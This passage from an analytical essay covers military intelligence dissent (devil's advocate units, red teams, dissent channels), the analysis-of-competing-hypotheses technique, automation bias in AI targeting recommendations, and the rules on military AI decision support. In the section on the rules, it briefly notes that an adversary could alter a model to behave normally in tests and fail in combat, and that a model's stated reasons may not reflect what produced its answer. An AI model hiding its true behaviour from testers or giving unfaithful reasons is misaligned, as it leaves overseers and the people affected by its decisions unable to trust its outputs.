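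These experiments compare objections that somebody has already made, so they don't show how many sincere dissenters would have kept quiet in front of a general. Protecting the speaker is the main reason for appointing a critic. An appointed critic may also work better than some other formal methods. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Some used a devil's advocate and others used dialectical inquiry, in which people debate two plans built on opposing assumptions. The devil's-advocate groups produced better assumptions but took longer.

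After the 1973 failure, Israeli Military Intelligence made the role permanent. In 1974 it created a department to check and contradict the assessments of its other branches, according to the magazine Al Majalla. Israelis often call the department Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly that the opposite turned out to be true.

The head of the IDF's Devil's Advocate Unit warned four times in the three weeks before Hamas's 2023 attack that the group might soon start a confrontation, according to a Channel 12 report cited in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He sent notes to senior military and political leaders on 21 and 26 September and made the same case at two meetings, one attended by the head of Military Intelligence. This account comes from a letter he wrote in December, after the attack, but an inquiry could easily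 check the dated notes.

He thought Hamas would act because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. He could reach the country's leaders, but he apparently argued from diplomacy alone, and the published passages don't mention Jericho Wall, Hamas's attack plan. V., the signals analyst, knew the plan but couldn't get past mid-level officers. A former head of the unit, cited in The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel’s October 7 Intelligence Failures*, says that a strategic warning has to combine all sources. In this case, that would have meant putting V.'s evidence and the unit's argument in the same paper.

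Leaders also have a sensible reason to discount a permanent critic. Suppose that 10 percent of official assessments are wrong, and that a devil's advocate unit objects to all of these and to 90 percent of the correct ones, because objecting is its job. An assessment the unit objects to still has only about an 11 percent chance of being wrong. If an ordinary analyst objects to half of the wrong assessments and only 5 percent of the correct ones, an assessment that analyst objects to has about a 53 percent chance of being wrong. A devil's advocate is therefore useful mainly for new evidence or arguments, and leaders have to read each objection to see whether it contains any.

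The army now wants senior intelligence officers to listen to junior ones who challenge them, according to Israel National News' *The quiet revolution in Military Intelligence*. The same reform doubles the number of intelligence officers in each battalion and shortens the time between finding a target and firing at it. The extra officers could do more checking, but the shorter interval gives them less time for it.

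### Red teams and dissent on the record

A red team is a group assigned to attack a plan or assessment as an adversary or critic would. In Millennium Challenge, an American war game held in 2002, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side and sank much of the American fleet in a simulated surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next. This was defensible because thousands of people were there to practise other things, but commanders then learned less about how the fleet would fare against such an enemy.

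Red teams can also cast doubt on a correct judgement. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, a team reviewed the evidence that he was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. One member put the chance as low as 40 percent, below the estimates of the analysts who had built the case. President Obama went ahead with the raid, and bin Laden was there. The lower estimate wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the evidence was circumstantial. The red teams that Israel's Southern Command set up before October 2023, by contrast, largely agreed with the prevailing view. Judging red teams requires a record of how often their objections were right, including the ones leaders ignored, and a few famous cases don't provide that.

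Putting a dissent in writing preserves it for later review. The 2002 estimate on Iraq recorded the State Department's disagreement about nuclear weapons, so later inquiries could see who had been right, but the dissent had little effect at the time. Readers also need to know who disagrees. The public version of the estimate said that some specialists thought the aluminium tubes were for conventional weapons, but not that the Energy Department, which employed the government's centrifuge experts, was among the doubters.

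Since 1971, American diplomats have been able to send objections to the Secretary of State's policy staff through a formal Dissent Channel. Twenty-three diplomats used it in July 2021 to warn that Kabul might fall soon after American troops left Afghanistan, the Wall Street Journal later reported. The city fell in mid-August. The department's rules allow up to 60 working days for a full reply, which may be fast enough for a policy dispute but is too slow for an officer who doubts a target due to be struck that night.

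Ombudsmen for intelligence analysts are slower still. In January 2021 Barry Zulauf, the ombudsman for the American agencies, reported on their work about foreign interference in the 2020 election. He found that analysts covering Russia and China had used different standards, and he described political distortion by analysts as well as pressure from officials above them. Zulauf was an insider with access to the people involved, and his report was frank, but it reached Congress two months after the vote.

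Britain has tried to make objecting an ordinary duty. The Iraq Inquiry under Sir John Chilcot concluded in 2016 that the flawed intelligence should have been challenged and was not. The Ministry of Defence then issued a handbook, *The Good Operation*, which asks staff to offer "reasonable challenge" and leaders to invite it. Matie Flowers's 1977 experiment gives some support to having leaders invite challenge, since student teams produced more solutions when their leaders invited every view. There seems to be no public evaluation of whether British officers now object more often, and under the handbook their careers still depend on the superiors they would be challenging.

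In 2011 the US Director of National Intelligence abolished the specialist post of national intelligence officer for warning, on the grounds that every analyst should watch for surprises. Hanauer and Connell write that analysts get little or no training in this.

### Laying out the evidence in a grid

Many agencies also try to improve the analysis itself. American and British analysts learn "structured techniques", and one of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), developed by the CIA officer Richards Heuer. ACH is meant to counter confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes.

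The analyst lists every plausible explanation across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, then rates how well each item fits each explanation, from 2 (very consistent) to −2 (very inconsistent). The analyst then adds up only the negative ratings for each explanation, and the one with the total closest to zero ranks as the most likely. The grid for the invented ammunition depot might look like this.

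| Evidence | Active depot | Grain market | Empty site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorries at the loading ramp | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Stalls in the yard | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| No guards at the gate | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| An army quartermaster's call about a delivery | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Total of negative ratings | −3 | −1 | −5 |

The market is the best explanation in the grid, and filling in the grid made the analyst consider it even though the database had left it out. The analyst should then remove evidence that fits every explanation equally, test how much the result depends on one or two pieces of evidence, and list future signs that would change the result.

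However, the scoring rule has serious faults. If the analyst added a fourth column, "some other use", and rated everything in it 0 because the phrase is too vague to conflict with anything, that column would win with a total of 0. The grid also has no place for the base rate. Suppose 95 of every 100 compounds listed as depots still are depots, the other five are markets, and this evidence is ten times as likely at a market as at a depot. Bayes' rule then gives odds of 95 to 50 in favour of the depot, or about 66 percent, but ACH picks the market. A commander should still refuse to strike a place with a one-in-three chance of being a market, but needs the percentage to make that judgement.

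*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) tested the technique (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts with about 14 months' experience on average. Half took a half-day course in ACH and had to use it, while the rest used any method they liked. Everyone had to work out which of four invented tribes a prisoner belonged to, using each tribe's share of the population and 12 facts about him, such as his language and whether he had a job. By Bayes' rule, the most likely tribe had a 46 percent chance.

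| What the analysts did | With ACH | Own method |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all the relevant evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well each fact separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) made the analysts more thorough but no more accurate. Picking a tribe at random would have been right a quarter of the time, so neither group did well. Only five of the trained analysts followed the ACH rule of counting only negative ratings. Most added up the evidence on both sides, which is arguably more sensible.

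The researchers also asked the same analysts for the probability of each tribe. The four figures should add up to 100 percent, but their totals averaged 154 percent without ACH and 177 percent with it. This inconsistency can be corrected statistically, by recalibration. If an analyst gives 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent, a total of 120, subtracting five points from each gives the closest set that adds up to 100. Recalibration cut the analysts' average error from 23 percentage points to 15. Averaging the recalibrated figures of all 50 analysts cut it to 9, and groups of only three achieved most of the benefit of averaging.

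Part of this gain is arithmetic, because recalibrating random numbers also reduced their average error, from 33 points to 21. But averaging the estimates of more analysts also ranked the tribes more accurately, which averaging random numbers did not. The method takes little effort and doesn't require analysts to think differently. It needs numerical probabilities, though, and can't correct a mistake that everybody shares. If fifty analysts had all believed Curveball, the fabricator behind the claims about Iraq's mobile laboratories, averaging their estimates would still have produced a confident, wrong answer.

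Defenders of ACH can object that real intelligence doesn't come as exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel (2020) used vaguer material in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*. They asked 227 Canadian graduates, none recruited as analysts, whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. The evidence included words such as "likely" and informants with different reliability ratings. ACH again gave no advantage, though this experiment tested whether people's judgements were consistent, not whether they were right. Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment in which ACH users mistakenly treated two perfectly correlated facts as separate evidence, much as analysts did with Curveball's reports. The ACH users did so even more when the researchers made the overlap obvious.

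A completed grid might still help a supervisor see at a glance that a target depended on a single old record. Dhami and colleagues note that there is little evidence on whether ACH improves work in groups. They doubt it would do better on real problems, which are messier than their puzzle.

Short training in probability has produced better results. In a 2015 experiment that Karvetski and Mandel summarise, analysts judged the probabilities of two explanations and then chose between them. Only 53 percent consistently chose the one they had rated more likely. After brief training in Bayesian reasoning, 83 percent did. American agencies have also run a prediction market, in which people bet on events and the prices serve as forecasts. Its supporters claim it forecast events better than traditional analysis. Mandel (2019), who favours statistical methods himself, advises some scepticism about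 that comparison.

### Getting people to check the machine

An AI recommendation also tempts people to stop thinking, and Kahn and colleagues propose to counter this through training, design and working procedures. Such remedies have been tested mostly on students, paid volunteers, pilots and doctors, not on people approving strikes.

Training works best against the kind of automation bias in which people follow wrong instructions. In 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues taught people in a simulated cockpit about automation bias and the errors it causes. The trained participants followed fewer wrong instructions but still missed events that the automation failed to report. In 2008, Elin Bahner and colleagues exposed some of 24 engineering students to rare failures of an automated system during training. Those students later checked the system's diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely.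 A targeting staff could do the same by mixing known errors into the recommendations it uses in training.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026), Ringquist and Thompson, two instructors at the US Army's staff college, want officers to train against overreliance on AI even if the software is accurate. Following Aristotle, they argue that people acquire judgement by exercising it, so officers who keep deferring to AI may lose the ability to decide alone. Their argument is philosophical, but some medical evidence supports it. In 2025, researchers reported that when doctors at four Polish clinics worked without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28 percent of colonoscopies before the clinics adopted it and 22 percent afterwards. Other changes at the clinics could explain some of the drop. Regular practice without AI would be a reasonable precaution for officers.

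People can also state their own judgement before they see the machine's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two similar designs in 2021 with 199 online volunteers, who chose healthier ingredients for meals. The designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, but people liked the most effective ones least. But Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found in 2022 that veterinary radiologists who recorded a diagnosis first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. The West Point cadets also answered before seeing any advice, so their low error rate may not apply to a screen that shows the recommendation first.

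Displaying the system's confidence helps some people more than others. In a 2006 simulator experiment, pilots who saw a continually updated confidence reading from a system that advised them about ice on the aircraft had fewer stalls. In a 2020 experiment with online volunteers, confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's accuracy but didn't improve their decisions, probably because they had little information that the AI lacked. An officer can do more with the date of the data, because a label such as "Photograph taken in 2013" suggests asking for a new photograph. Public tests of showing the age of data are hard to find, and the alerts in the Iran campaign suggest that people under pressure will click past such warnings. A stronger design would block approval until somebody had attached a recent image or a named officer had accepted the risk in writing.

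A second reviewer helps much less than one might expect. Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews made automation errors as often as people working alone. The second reviewer also has to check different evidence. Suppose 100 recommendations are wrong, 50 because of a mistake visible in the folder and 50 because the folder is out of date. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of the visible mistakes finds 40. A second, equally skilled reviewer using the same folder finds eight of the remaining ten visible mistakes. A second reviewer who instead compares each site with a new photograph and catches 80 percent of the outdated folders finds another 40.

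Nobody appears to have published a trial of limits on tempo, such as a maximum number of recommendations per reviewer per hour. The case for them is that 72 seconds isn't long enough to request a new photograph. A limit would also be easy to audit from the system's logs, unlike an instruction to review carefully.

A language model could act as the critic. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2022 that people found about 50 percent more flaws in summaries when they had critiques written by a model. In 2024, Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues had a language model argue against another AI's recommendations in group discussions, and found some evidence that this helped civilian groups rely on the AI more appropriately. A model doesn't risk a career by disagreeing, but work by Nemeth and colleagues gives reason to expect people to dismiss its objections because they know it was assigned to object. If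 it is given only the same outdated files as everyone else, it will also miss the same errors.

### What the rules cover

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, is the main American policy on lethal autonomy. It requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and that senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before the military develops and fields them. It distinguishes weapons that can select and attack targets on their own from those that attack only targets a person has selected.

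Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive doesn't cover software that only recommends targets. They think officials have neglected such software because those officials assume that anyone who makes the final choice has exercised judgement. Maven recommended the school in Minab and people approved it, so the directive's controls on weapons that choose their own targets did nothing to prevent the strike.

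Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive. For each engagement, the Pentagon would have to name one person in the chain of command as accountable for the use of AI. Operators would have to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle, and lawyers would review the software as they review a new weapon. The system would also keep readable records of its reasoning, which would help an inquiry. A language model's written reasons don't always reflect what produced its answer, so Rosen and Anderson-Samways ask for records that do. They also call for better security and more testing, because careful reviewers could miss tampering, such as an adversary altering a model to behave normally in tests and fail in combat.

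Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, agrees that having a person in front of a screen gives a false sense of security. But she reads "appropriate levels of human judgment" as broad enough to cover every military use of AI, and trusts testing, doctrine and training more than a general requirement for human control. Both sides accept that approval alone proves little, and they differ mainly over whether the Pentagon needs a new written requirement that its staff do more than approve.

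Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 provides for a Pentagon team to develop a standard way to assess AI models. The standard could cover models in decision-support systems, although a model that passes can still give bad advice when its data are old. An earlier act requires annual reports to Congress on autonomous weapons, but not on software that only gives advice.

| Rule or forum | Does it reach decision support? | Force |
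|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No, according to its critics | Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change |
| Section 1533, 2026 | Yes, where the models it assesses are used for advice | American law |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Yes | Voluntary |
| UN exchanges, June 2026 | Yes | Discussion only |
| Laws of war | Yes, through the duties of those who plan attacks | Binding |

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and dozens of states have endorsed it. It treats automation bias as a risk that training should reduce. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) objects that vague talk of "responsibility" in such documents can obscure states' existing duties under the laws of war.

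Human Rights Watch wrote that briefing for informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, which the UN General Assembly had called for in Resolution 80/58. It wanted an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states had met several conditions, including that systems work at a speed and scale their users can mentally handle. A separate group of UN experts has been negotiating over autonomous weapons, and Kahn notes that its draft text also mentions automation bias.

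### Whether checking costs lives

Every added check takes time, and a missile launcher may fire while officers wait for a second opinion. Adding a person can also make a good machine perform worse. Kahn gives the example of the US Navy telling F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because the computer flies the launch more safely. Returning to fully manual targeting wouldn't eliminate errors, as the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade showed. A moratorium would also stop uses of AI that might find civilians near a target.

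The strength of this objection depends on the target. Suppose that 5 percent of recommendations are wrong, a half-hour check catches 60 percent of those, and a mistaken strike kills 50 people. Each check then saves 1.5 lives on average. If the target is a fixed depot and half an hour's delay has a 1 percent chance of leading to the deaths of 20 soldiers, the delay loses an average of 0.2 lives, far fewer than the check saves. If the target is a launcher that will probably be gone in twenty minutes and would kill five people on average if it escaped, a 90 percent chance of losing it means an average of 4.5 deaths, more than the check prevents. The figures are invented, but they show why one rule for every target would be a mistake. They also assume that the catapult's advantage doesn't apply. The Navy knows how well its launch computer performs, but nobody has published an error rate for Maven.

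Checking fixed targets would require few staff. American forces hit about 340 targets a day in Iran. Spending half an hour checking each one would take 170 hours of work a day, or about 21 people on eight-hour shifts, in a military where more than 100,000 people use Maven. The first day's 1,000 targets would have needed about 63 people for one shift.

Human Rights Watch argues that the law requires every feasible precaution and that, although what is feasible depends on circumstances, an armed force can't create the time pressure itself and then use it as an excuse. Commanders might answer that an overwhelming first strike protects their own troops by surprising the enemy. That could justify attacking every target on the same morning, but not leaving all the checking to the last few days. Analysts had about nine years to check the Minab record without delaying any attack.
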